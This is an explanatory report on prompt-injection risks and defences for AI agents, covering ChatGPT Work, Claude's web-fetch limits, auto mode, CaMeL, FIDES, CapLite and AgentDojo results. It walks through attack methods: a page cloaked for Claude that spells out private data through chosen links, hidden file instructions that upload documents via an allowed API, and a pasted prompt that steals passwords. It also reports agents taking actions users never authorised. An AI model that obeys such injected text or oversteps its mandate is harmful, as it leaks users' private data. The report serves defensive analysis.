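On 9 July 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Work, which is meant for tasks with a definite result, such as a slide deck, an analysis or a regular update. Willison (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Work*, examined the version that runs in OpenAI's cloud and is available to subscribers paying at least $20 a month. A separate desktop version can open files and run programs on the user's own computer.

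Willison found that code run by ChatGPT can reach the internet in Work but not in ordinary chat. Users can restrict it to a list of domains, but the default appears to allow all of them. He called this internet access by far the most exciting feature, because Work can download and install software and use it to interact with other websites. An attacker who got an instruction into the session could use the same access to upload a whole file to any server that will accept it, so checking the addresses of the pages an agent opens would not be enough to prevent this.

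Work also has a full Chrome browser that can load pages and fill in forms. Willison notes that when a site requires a password, the user can take over and type it without the model seeing it. This keeps the password safe but doesn't limit what the agent can do in the account after the user signs in. If the account is a mailbox, signing in gives the agent private data, strangers' text and a way to send messages.

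Ordinary chat starts each conversation with an empty set of files, whereas Work keeps its files and shares them between sessions. Willison had accumulated 171 folders, and changes made in one running session appeared immediately in the others. This helps with a report that takes a week to write, but an injected instruction saved in a file could also carry over into a later session, which is the problem mbgsec raised about Meta's rule.

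Users can also schedule tasks, so Work may run when nobody is there to approve an action. It can build and publish websites too. These are private at first, but if the user makes one public, outsiders can see anything the agent then puts on it. Under OpenAI's ranking of app actions, writing to a public page would be high risk.

Willison filed his analysis under his "lethal trifecta" tag. According to The AI Wire's *Simon Willison's hands-on test of ChatGPT Work* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had not explained how Work defends itself against prompt injection. He expected it to use Codex's automatic review of actions, but had not seen this confirmed. He found the documentation so thin that he asked Work to describe itself, and it listed 223 tools, including six he had added. Anyone counting the ways data could leave would have to start with that list.

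It is also unclear how far Lockdown Mode applies to Work. The help page, which OpenAI updated around the start of December 2026, says that the mode turns off agent mode and doesn't affect Codex, but doesn't mention Work. The desktop version of Work runs in the app formerly called Codex, which makes the exception for Codex harder to interpret. An organisation that relies on Lockdown Mode would be wise to check this before giving its staff access to Work.

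OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), published on 29 September, describes the defences of a related product, always-on agents that each have their own computer and work across the apps a user connects. Each dot has a protected workspace, users can set rules for what it may do, and a separate check runs before it acts. Like Meta's Muse, dots can therefore still take outbound actions and rely on supervision. Work may have similar safeguards, but a description of dots is only weak evidence that it does.

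## Claude's limits on web addresses and automatic review of actions

Anthropic's assistant Claude can read a user's mail and files and also open live web pages, which ChatGPT cannot do in Lockdown Mode. Anthropic limits the danger by using ordinary software to restrict which web addresses Claude may open, and a second model to review actions that the user would otherwise have to approve.

### Addresses that Claude may open

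Claude's web fetch tool, which opens pages, sends no attachments or form data. To get the purchasing manager's price ceiling through it, an attacker therefore needs an injected instruction that makes Claude put the figure in the address it opens, as in ShadowLeak.

Anthropic released web fetch to developers in September 2025 with a rule against this. Willison wrote at the time that Claude could open only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, for example because the user had typed them or a search had returned them. An attacker can list addresses on a page, but can't include the one that contains the price ceiling without knowing the price. Claude would have to compose that address itself, and the software would refuse to open it even if Claude followed the attacker's instruction. Willison found the same restriction when he tested the consumer Claude app.

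OpenAI's link check tests whether an address is publicly known, whereas Anthropic's rule depends on where Claude got the address. The rule needs no record of the public web, and it lets Claude open an unlisted page if the user has pasted in its address.

The rule gave less protection to developers building an email assistant. It permitted addresses that appeared in user messages or in results from the developer's own tools. Willison pointed out that many applications paste untrusted text into user messages. An assistant that fetched mail through one of the developer's tools could also open any link a stranger had emailed. Anthropic advised developers to use web fetch only in trusted environments or with non-sensitive data, which rules out most mailboxes.

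### Data theft one letter at a time

In *The Memory Heist*, Paul (2026) describes how he got private data past the rule in the ordinary Claude chat app. He did not need a connected mailbox, because he could use Claude's memory instead. Every new conversation includes a daily summary of the user's recent chats, and Claude can also search the full history.

Paul first asked Claude to open an address on his own site that ended with his name, and the software blocked the request. He then found that Claude could follow links on any page it had already opened, so he built a page on his site with one link for each letter of the alphabet. Each link led to another page with the same choice. Claude could spell out a name by following these permitted links one after another, and the server's log recorded the path.

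He still had to get Claude to do this for a stranger. Simple injections were unreliable, so he made the site look like a business with a security check that asked AI assistants to identify their users. Claude gave away his full name, employer and home town, and its reply showed no sign of the leak. According to *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026), the site served this version only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person checking the page would have seen something else.

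Anthropic told Paul that it had already found the problem internally, and it paid him no bounty. It has since stopped web fetch from following links in the pages it fetches. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* reports the same fix and says it prevents the attack "for now".

The gap was part of the documented design. Anthropic's September 2025 documentation for developers listed addresses from earlier fetch results among the permitted ones, presumably because following links is the normal way to use the web. The fix stops Claude from following those links. If the manager asks Claude to look at a valve maker's home page, Claude can no longer open the price list from there unless the manager pastes in its address or Claude finds it with a search.

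### How much one click reveals

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice among *n* equally likely links carries log₂ *n* bits, so a choice among 26 carries about 4.7 bits.

If the price ceiling is a whole number of pounds from 1 to 1,000, three clicks are enough to reveal it exactly, because they can distinguish 17,576 possibilities. Two clicks can distinguish only 26 × 26 = 676. Paul's pages also had a link for a hyphen, so each click offered 27 choices. The ten characters of his name, including the hyphen, could carry about 47.5 bits.

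The rule stopped Claude from writing data into an address, but Claude could still send data by choosing among addresses that someone else had written. Anthropic's fix leaves an attacker able to offer some choices, but far fewer. If a search returned eight pages run by the same attacker, Claude's choice of which to open would reveal up to three bits. The attacker would first have to get those pages into the results, which is much harder than putting links on a page. But some secrets are as small as a single bit, such as whether the company would accept a price increase, and Claude could reveal that by opening a page or not. Lockdown Mode avoids this problem because a site's owner can't see which stored pages ChatGPT reads.

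A limit on which pages an agent can open does not stop data from leaving through its search tool. Willison describes a September 2025 attack on an agent from Notion, which makes note-taking software. The agent's search tool accepted full web addresses as well as search terms, so instructions in a malicious PDF could make the agent use it to send a company's client list to an attacker's server.

### An allowed domain that accepted uploads

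Developers can restrict web fetch further with an allowlist of domains. Willison considers this much stronger, provided that nobody can use a listed domain to send data out, which he warns is tricky to ensure. This difficulty arose with Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office work, in January 2026, within days of its launch.

Cowork works on files in a folder that the user selects. It ran its code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the real one, and could contact only domains on an approved list. The list included the domain of Anthropic's programming interface, which Cowork needs to work.

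PromptArmor found that a file in the folder could contain hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to Anthropic's file storage, where they appeared in the attacker's account. The network filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on its list of allowed addresses. This attack could take whole documents, rather than the few words that Paul's attack extracted letter by letter.

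Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* concludes that an allowlist is better understood as a "capability grant", since allowing a domain means allowing everything anyone can do there. Anthropic's fix was a program inside the virtual machine that inspects each request to Anthropic's API and passes only those carrying the access token issued to that machine. The program has to run there because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those sent by any other customer's software.

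The fix works because Anthropic can tell its user's account from the attacker's. The same fix can't improve an allowlist of email recipients, because an attacker in the supplier's mailbox is using the supplier's account.

The virtual machine also protects less once the user connects other services. Anthropic says that a compromised Claude could reach only the selected folder "until the user adds connectors", which link Claude to services such as Gmail. The limits on which domains the virtual machine may contact don't apply to messages that Claude sends through Gmail.

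### How people respond to approval requests

If software can't tell good messages from bad ones by their destination, a person can read each message before it goes out. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, called human approval the best defence then available but doubted that people would check every request. He also considered letting software approve the less risky actions, but this made him very nervous because attackers look for the unusual cases that a statistical system gets wrong.

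Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's agent for programmers approve 97% of its requests to run a command or take some other step. That alone doesn't show carelessness, since most commands are harmless. But users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude presents for approval, so they seem to think about plans and approve individual steps with little thought. At some point, 62% of users have either turned off the requests or told Claude Code to stop asking about a type of shell command.

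To measure how well people catch a bad request, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in a practice environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic reviewer, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

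Anthropic also reports how often one caught a command that the other missed, and the remaining cells of this table follow by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. That calculation doesn't account for people probably being more careful if they saw fewer requests. But even early in a session, testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands, and this fell to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

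Given the sample size, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. It is less certain that the figure applies to people doing their own work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, but knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want auto mode to perform better.

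A short reply to a supplier is much easier for a person to check than a shell command, which can be hard to read even for a programmer. Anthropic says that office workers shouldn't have to judge shell commands. The study is good evidence that people approve routine technical requests without much thought, but it doesn't show what share of bad emails they would catch.

### How auto mode reviews an action

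Anthropic introduced auto mode as a preview on 24 March 2026 and opened it to all Claude Code users on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On 14 August, it became the default for new sessions on most plans.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two checks. The first scans whatever Claude's tools return, such as web pages and files. If something looks like an injection, the software adds a warning before Claude reads it. The second uses a language model to review Claude's actions before they take effect. Some actions skip this review, including reading files and editing files in the project folder. For the rest, the model makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking. It reasons at length only if that decision is to block.

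The reviewer sees the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions. Anthropic hides web pages and files from it so that an attacker's text can't reach it directly. Anthropic also hides Claude's explanations so that Claude can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. If the reviewer blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

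In Anthropic's first tests, this system mistakenly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for them could be from about 9 to 30%. Anthropic wrote that auto mode should not replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

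In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a user who asks Claude to tidy up some proposed code changes has not authorised it to overwrite the project's history.

besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test that focused on this kind of ambiguity. The test used 128 scenarios drawn from four routine jobs, such as restarting a service, with instructions that varied in precision. Claude took 142 actions it should not have taken, and auto mode let 115 (81%) through. Some never reached the reviewer, but it missed 70% of those that did. The exact figures deserve some caution because the test used an older model and another Claude model did much of the grading. Still, the gap between the 81% missed here and the 11% missed in Anthropic's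 study suggests that the reviewer is much better at spotting an obviously dangerous command than at working out what a vague request permits.

Email requests are often vague. Suppose a manager tells Claude to answer a supplier using the forecast spreadsheet, and an instruction hidden in the supplier's email gets Claude to include the price ceiling. The reviewer receives the manager's request and the proposed reply, but not the supplier's email, which would show that the supplier asked only about quantities. Because the manager named both the spreadsheet and the recipient, disclosing the price could reasonably appear authorised.

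Automatic review is easier for programming than for email. By default, the reviewer trusts only the project the user is working on, and Anthropic has since told it never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination. Programmers seldom need to do that, and they can run the command by hand when they do. An email assistant can't have such a rule, because sending information from private files to outsiders is a large part of its job.

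A reviewer that judges actions by the user's wishes also fails if an attacker can influence what the user types. In February 2026, before auto mode's release, an Anthropic researcher tested this by emailing a colleague a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine set-up instructions, but one step sent the colleague's cloud passwords to an outside server. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that a classifier would find nothing unusual in such a case, and that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the theft.

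Auto mode has improved since its release. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI safety, spent two weeks adding artificial attacks to records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of these attacks to strengthen the reviewer, and the reviewer's miss rate across the full set fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement extended to attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so some of that difference may come from who they were and what they were working on.

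### No successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code against prompt injection. Trajectory Labs attacked it ten times in each of 72 scenarios, which Anthropic had not seen beforehand. A successful attack would have caused serious harm outside the test, such as data theft or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

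The attacks did succeed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the coding agent Codex. They worked in 137 of 720 attempts (19.03%) with full access and 42 of 720 (5.83%) with OpenAI's own automatic reviewer. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the 5.83% figure may be out of date.

The true success rate can be above zero even if no attempt in a test succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, roughly 3/*n*.

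The right value of *n* is debatable because all ten runs of a scenario use the same attack. If the attack fails in the first run, it will probably fail in the other nine. In the extreme case, repeating a scenario adds no information and the test contains only 72 independent attempts. The last column of the table shows how many independent attempts would give an attacker an even chance of at least one success if the true rate were as high as the bound.

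| What counts as independent | *n* | Upper bound on success rate | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every attempt | 720 | 0.4% | 167 |
| Only the scenarios | 72 | 4% | 17 |

The right bound is probably somewhere between these two, and the real success rate may be far below both. Testing three models raises the total to 2,160 attempts but doesn't tighten the bound in the second row, because all three models faced the same 72 scenarios.

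Both bounds apply only to attacks like those in the test. Trajectory Labs had tuned its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and didn't adapt them to the newer ones. A determined attacker would keep adjusting. On another benchmark, Opus 4.7 resisted almost all single attempts but failed far more often when attackers could adapt over 100 tries.

The test also provides only weak evidence about what the automatic reviewer would do once an attacker had fooled a model. Without auto mode or any other safeguard, only 0.09% of the attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded on average, which would be two successes in 2,160 attempts if those are the same three models. Auto mode therefore had almost nothing to catch. The low rate is strong evidence that the models have become much harder to fool.

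### Willison's doubts and a later attack

Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic wrote that the company should have called its article "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison would love to believe that claim. He accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve one action after another, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study.

He worries less about accidents than about injections, and wants more independent confirmation of the 720-attempt result. Above all, he doesn't see how any reviewer could recognise a harmful step that looks like an ordinary part of the task and seems to come from a source the agent has reason to trust. The results have made him more interested in running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

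Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Trajectory Labs test. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, reported on 1 September that a researcher had tricked Claude Code into running an attacker's code in up to 80% of attempts, and that Anthropic said the behaviour was working as designed. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the attack was different, but it shows how little we can infer about other scenarios from a bound calculated from 72 of them.

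### What Claude may do in a mailbox

At first, Claude's Gmail connector could search mail and write drafts but not send them. When Anthropic added sending, 9to5Google noted that Claude could send a reply the user had never seen, although by default it asked for approval.

That default changed within months. In *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude*, Anthropic announced a single assistant combining Cowork's abilities with ordinary chat, and promised users "the final say". *Cowork and chat become one Claude* (Vonk, 2026) dates the merger to 16 September and lists manual approval as the new app's default. On 22 October, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

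According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude can send, reply to and forward email, create, change and delete calendar events, manage their guest lists, and share files in Google Drive. In manual mode, it asks before each action it takes for the user, unless an organisation has let its members relax this. In auto mode, it can do all of these things without asking, unless the automatic check flags the action or the organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that "the check can miss risky actions".

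Claude can therefore read a stranger's email, look something up in a private file and send a reply without any person seeing it first. The limit on web addresses does not affect that reply, so the only remaining protections are the model's resistance to injection and the automatic reviewer. Anthropic says it used its findings from Claude Code to strengthen auto mode in its other products, but the figures it published with those findings cover only Claude Code. An assistant that answers suppliers has to decide many times a day how much it may tell an outsider, which coding agents have to do much less often.

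Users can restore some human control by switching back to manual mode, or by setting an individual tool to "Always ask" where that option exists. Anthropic's Chrome extension and desktop app also have a mode called Skip, which turns off both the user's approval and the automatic check.

The purchasing manager would probably do best to require approval for sending email and sharing files, and leave the rest to auto mode. The manager would then see a few requests a day, each in plain language, instead of hundreds. Calendar changes also need approval if outsiders or colleagues can see the events, as in Miggo's attack on Gemini. The manager would have to give up overnight replies, since each email would wait for approval.

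## CaMeL and related designs that keep all three ingredients

In auto mode, the same Claude model reads a stranger's email and decides what to do next, and a reviewer then checks the decision. In other designs, one model plans from the user's request alone, and a different model, which cannot act, reads the email. An assistant built this way can have private data, untrusted input and outbound action in one session, because instructions hidden in the email never reach the model that chooses the actions. But some office tasks require reading the email before making a plan.

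### Two models and a controller

Willison proposed the basic design in April 2023. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, an ordinary program, runs the tools, stores their output and passes messages between the models.

If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the controller fetches the email, stores it under a name such as VAR1, and passes only the name to the privileged model. The privileged model outputs a request to summarize VAR1, so the controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2. The privileged model then outputs a request to display VAR2. An instruction in the email to delete the inbox would reach only the quarantined model, which cannot delete anything.

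Willison's one exception lets the quarantined model answer the privileged model directly if software can check that the answer belongs to a fixed set of categories, since a single word such as "invoice" can't contain an instruction. The privileged model must refer to any longer text by name, without seeing it.

He called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and the protection fails if a single programming mistake lets a stranger's text reach the privileged model. The quarantined model's output can still mislead the user, for example if a summary includes instructions to paste scrambled text into a website.

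### Sending Bob a document

Two years later, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out another weakness and proposed a system called CaMeL to fix it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes their example. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name.

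With Willison's two models, the privileged model plans to find the notes, extract the document's name and Bob's address from them, fetch the document and send it. The quarantined model does the extraction. An attacker who has altered the notes can't add a step to this plan, but can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The assistant then follows the plan and sends the document to the attacker.

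CaMeL handles the request as follows:

1. A planner, which sees only the user's request, writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When a step needs something from the notes, the interpreter calls a reader, a model with no tools whose answer must have a stated form, such as an email address.
3. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. The address came from the notes, so it gets the same untrusted label as the notes.
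4. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The policy might always allow reading a file, but allow sending an email only to a trusted recipient.

The attacker's address is not on the user's list of trusted recipients, so the interpreter stops and prompts the user. Neither model has to detect the attack. If the notes contain Bob's real address and he is on the list, the interpreter sends the document without prompting the user.

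The document's name also comes from the notes, and a wrong name can still pass the policy check. An attacker could make the reader return "salary review" instead of "project plan". If the policy checks only the recipient, Bob receives the salary review, which helps the attacker if the attacker is Bob or has taken over his account. A stricter policy could use the labels to refuse to send Bob any file he isn't already allowed to read. But people often ask for a document because they can't open it themselves, so it would interrupt many honest requests. It would also let the assistant send the wrong file if Bob is allowed to read it, such as an outdated draft.

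Somebody has to write and maintain these policies. Debenedetti and colleagues list this among the reasons CaMeL doesn't fully solve prompt injection, along with the risk that users will tire of approving exceptions. Willison says he finds such policies hard to think through himself, despite two decades of work on application security. He still called CaMeL the first defence he had seen that claims strong guarantees, and liked that it relies on established security engineering instead of more AI.

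The split can also help with privacy. Reading is easier than planning, so a company could use a large cloud model as the planner and a small model on the user's computer as the reader. The cloud provider would then never receive the mail.

### Labels in FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that also hides untrusted text from the planner. It uses information-flow control, an older technique in which software labels data by source and sensitivity, then blocks actions that would combine labels in ways that aren't allowed. FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can be the set of people allowed to read it.

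When the assistant combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and its permitted readers are the people who may read both. Suppose the manager and the finance director may read the forecast spreadsheet, and the manager and the supplier may read the supplier's email. Only the manager may read a reply that draws on both, so a rule that messages may go only to permitted readers would block sending that reply to the supplier. The rule would block an honest reply with the quantity as well as one that revealed the price ceiling, because both have the same permitted readers.

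FIDES can also apply a looser rule. The decision to send and the choice of recipient must come from trusted input, but the text of the message may draw on untrusted mail. The manager asked for a reply to the supplier, so this rule allows the legitimate reply. It would also allow a reply containing the price ceiling if the model that wrote the text had read both the whole spreadsheet and a malicious email.

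The planner could avoid this by passing on only a part number and a quarter, as in the earlier example with two sessions, but it would need to know that the supplier is asking for a quantity. The manager said only to answer the supplier from the spreadsheet, so the planner would have to guess.

CaMeL's planner writes its program before the assistant reads anything, while the FIDES planner chooses one step at a time and can read trusted results along the way. Software replaces a result with a variable name only if showing it would make the planner's context less trusted. The planner can also send a question about hidden text to a separate model that has no tools, and restrict the answer to yes or no.

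Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the assistant to read three emails and add a meeting to the calendar if one of them requests it. The FIDES planner queries the separate model for a yes-or-no answer on whether there is such a request, and processes that answer. If it is yes, the planner has the model extract the details and passes them to the calendar tool without processing their contents. The planner receives only one bit from the emails, which is too little to carry an instruction. An attacker can still get an unwanted meeting added and choose its time and guests, but so can anyone who sends an ordinary meeting request.

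*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) treats CaMeL and FIDES as two implementations of Willison's design. FIDES controls what data goes into an action, but not what an outsider could infer from the order of the actions, and this limit matters for both kinds of planner. Paul's attack on Claude leaked data through a choice of links. Costa and colleagues decided that ruling out such leaks entirely would be too restrictive, because the assistant could then do almost nothing visible to outsiders after reading a private file.

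### What AgentDojo measures

Researchers usually test these designs on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark released with 97 user tasks in simulated versions of an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and the messaging program Slack. An attack hides an instruction where an outsider could have written it, such as in the body of an email. Ordinary code then checks the simulated environment to see, for example, whether an email was sent, so the result doesn't depend on a model's opinion (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026).

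Benign utility is the share of user tasks that an agent completes when nobody is attacking it. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Judging an agent requires both figures, since an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but completes no tasks. Some studies also report utility under attack, the share of attacked runs in which the agent still finishes the user's task.

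In tests by Costa and colleagues, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. FIDES let 21 attacks through with its policies off and none with them on. Hiding text helps, but the guarantee comes from the policies, because without them the planner can open a hidden value and follow instructions in it.

### CaMeL's utility and cost in three tests

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". Three groups who ran it in 2026 found that it stopped nearly every attack but completed far fewer tasks than an undefended agent. *Trident* (2026) compares CaMeL and FIDES with a new design, also called Trident. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tests defences on 15 open-weight models, most small enough to run on a personal computer. *Defense Composer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies lighter defences, with CaMeL as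 a reference point.

| Test | Model | Benign utility, undefended | Benign utility, CaMeL | Cost of CaMeL relative to undefended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trident* | GPT-4.1 | 82.5% | 42.3% | 2.8 times the price |
| *Trident* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.6% | 46.4% | 1.4 times the price |
| Chen and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 30.0% | 4.9 times the tokens |
| Xu and colleagues | Average of 15 open models | 59.4% | 24.9% | 3.3 times the tokens |

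In every test, CaMeL completed roughly half as many tasks as the undefended agent or fewer, with results ranging from 38% to 54%. The rows can't be ranked against each other because the tests used different models, and Chen and colleagues used only 40 of the tasks.

Weak models are part of the reason. The planner has to write a program that runs, and Xu and colleagues found that IBM's Granite-4.2-8B failed to do so in 68% of runs. Repeated attempts to repair broken programs also account for much of the token use. In Google's Gemma 4 family, the share of runs without a working program fell from 22.9% on the smallest model to 3.3% on the largest. But Sonnet 4.5, which is much more capable than any of these models, still finished fewer than half of the tasks with CaMeL.

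CaMeL stopped every attack in the tests on GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. Across the 15 open models, 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, 17 of them on one model.

The undefended Sonnet 4.5 also resisted all 909 AgentDojo attacks, so on that benchmark CaMeL nearly halved the model's usefulness without preventing any successful attacks. However, AgentDojo's standard attack is well known, and on a newer set of tasks 12.9% of attacks succeeded against the undefended Sonnet 4.5 and none against CaMeL. CaMeL's rules apply to whatever an attacker writes, including attacks that aren't in any benchmark yet, so a fixed set of attacks can measure the usefulness lost to the rules better than the protection they provide.

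### Two stacks with almost the same security

Developers can add more defences instead of redesigning the assistant. Chen and colleagues tested 13 defences in 65 configurations, alone or in stacks of up to four, on an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without any defence, the agent completed 80.0% of its tasks and 13.3% of attacks succeeded.

The defence that did best overall combined markers around untrusted text with a limit on the agent's tools, allowing only those the task seemed to need. Attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time, and the agent still completed 77.5% of its tasks while using 40% fewer tokens than without any defence. Choosing the tools in advance borrows a little from CaMeL, because an injected instruction can't make the agent use a tool that the software has already removed. This helps less when an email assistant's task is to reply, because the software has to leave it the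 sending tool.

Another stack of defenses marked untrusted text, removed suspicious passages, checked each proposed action against the user's task, and then removed anything that looked like a command. No attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only two of its 40 tasks (5%).

The researchers attributed 30 of the 38 failures to interactions between defences and six to a fault in one defence. In a related test, the marking software added symbols to a file's number, and the agent then asked for a file that didn't exist. After the researchers made sure a needed piece of information survived the cleaning step, the four-defence stack completed 35% of its tasks and still let no attacks through.

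The stack that completed two tasks would be the better product if attack success were the only measure. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers tailored attacks to each stack, and those attacks succeeded 8% of the time against both. Unlike CaMeL, neither stack has a rule that holds no matter what the attacker writes.

### CapLite and the words of the request

Xu and colleagues designed the CapLite defence to work even if the agent's model is too weak to write a program or a policy. The planner sees only the user's request and lists every action that will change something, leaving blanks for details. The assistant then reads the mail and files, but can't add to the list. Before each action, ordinary software checks that any recipient, amount, file or web address is one the user stated in the request. If one of these details appears only in an email, the assistant has to ask the user.

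None of the 13,935 attack attempts succeeded. CapLite used an average of 17,100 tokens per task, compared with 93,700 for CaMeL and 28,000 for the undefended agent. Its benign utility was 28.1%, not much higher than CaMeL's. CaMeL did better on the two larger Gemma models, which could write programs that go through a list of records or choose between actions based on the records' contents.

The researchers also tested letting the planner add actions after the assistant had read the untrusted text. On eight of the models, 53 of 7,432 attacks then succeeded, because an attacker could get the planner to add an action that used only names and values from the user's own request. No attacks succeeded when the list of actions was fixed in advance.

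CapLite would not protect the purchasing manager's price ceiling. If the manager typed the supplier's address into the request, CapLite would approve an email to that address. A model that has read both the supplier's message and the spreadsheet would write the email, and CapLite does not restrict the text. An instruction hidden in the supplier's message could therefore get the price ceiling into the reply. The perfect result means that no attacker added an action or changed an action's target, but an attacker could steal the price ceiling without doing either.

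### "Do what this email asks"

The user's request sometimes determines every action, as in *Trident*'s example of emailing Jane to say that the user will be 15 minutes late. A request to finish the pending tasks in Jane's email about a buffet specifies where to look and what the tasks concern, but not what they are. "Do what Jane's email says" specifies only where to look.

Researchers call a task context-dependent, or data-dependent, if the agent cannot choose its actions until it has read something. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 41 papers on defences and concluded that 34 of the defences, including CaMeL but not FIDES, cannot support such tasks.

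They distinguish five ways a task can depend on context. An agent may have to pick a tool, copy a value such as an account number, act only if some condition holds, work something out, such as which quote is cheapest, or follow instructions the user has told it to follow. CaMeL can handle some of these cases if the user's request is specific enough. For example, "Accept the invitation if it's before noon" is easy to turn into a program with a condition. But CaMeL's planner can't include an action it couldn't predict from the request.

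Such actions are routine for an email assistant because an inbox consists largely of requests from other people. A client's message may ask for a copy of a contract, a different delivery date and an introduction to a colleague. Users delegate a message like that to avoid reading it closely and working out the steps, so if they have to list the steps for the planner, the assistant saves them only the typing.

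A fixed plan fails here because it prevents the email from influencing the assistant's actions at all, and the user wanted it to have some influence. A client and an attacker can ask for a contract in the same words, and "deal with this email" gives the planner no way to determine which request the user would agree to.

AgentDojo contains few tasks of this kind. Costa and colleagues classified all 97 of its tasks, and their percentages imply that 20 are data-dependent, including only two of the 40 in the office workspace. The table compares these shares with the utility that a GPT-4o agent lost when the researchers replaced an ordinary undefended planner with FIDES and its policies.

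| Setting | Data-dependent tasks | Undefended | FIDES with policies | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 5.0% | 75.0% | 59.0% | 16.0 |
| Travel | 10.0% | 70.0% | 41.0% | 29.0 |
| Slack | 42.9% | 93.3% | 47.6% | 45.7 |
| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 52.5% | 46.3 |

The loss grows with the share of data-dependent tasks. Four settings are too few to prove that one causes the other, and some of the loss came from GPT-4o mixing up variable names. But many of the banking tasks failed because they were data-dependent, telling the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES seems to do the least harm in the workspace setting, which has the email and calendar tasks, probably because those tasks spell out what to do more fully than people usually do when they give an assistant access to their email.

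Costa and colleagues left the yes-or-no questions out of the version of FIDES they tested because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need them. A benchmark with more ordinary email tasks would have given them a reason to include the feature.

### Tasks that can't be planned in advance

*Trident* introduces ReplanInject, a benchmark of 45 tasks. In 43 of them, the agent has to read untrusted text to find out part of what it should do, a situation AgentDojo mostly leaves out. The attacker's instruction is in the same text, so the agent can't do the task without reading it.

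With GPT-4.1 and no attack, the undefended agent completed about 86% of ReplanInject tasks, slightly more than on AgentDojo, so the ReplanInject tasks aren't unusually difficult. CaMeL completed 7.4%, down from 42.3% on AgentDojo, and FIDES completed 4.4%. CaMeL completed about half as many tasks as the undefended agent on AgentDojo, but less than a tenth as many on ReplanInject.

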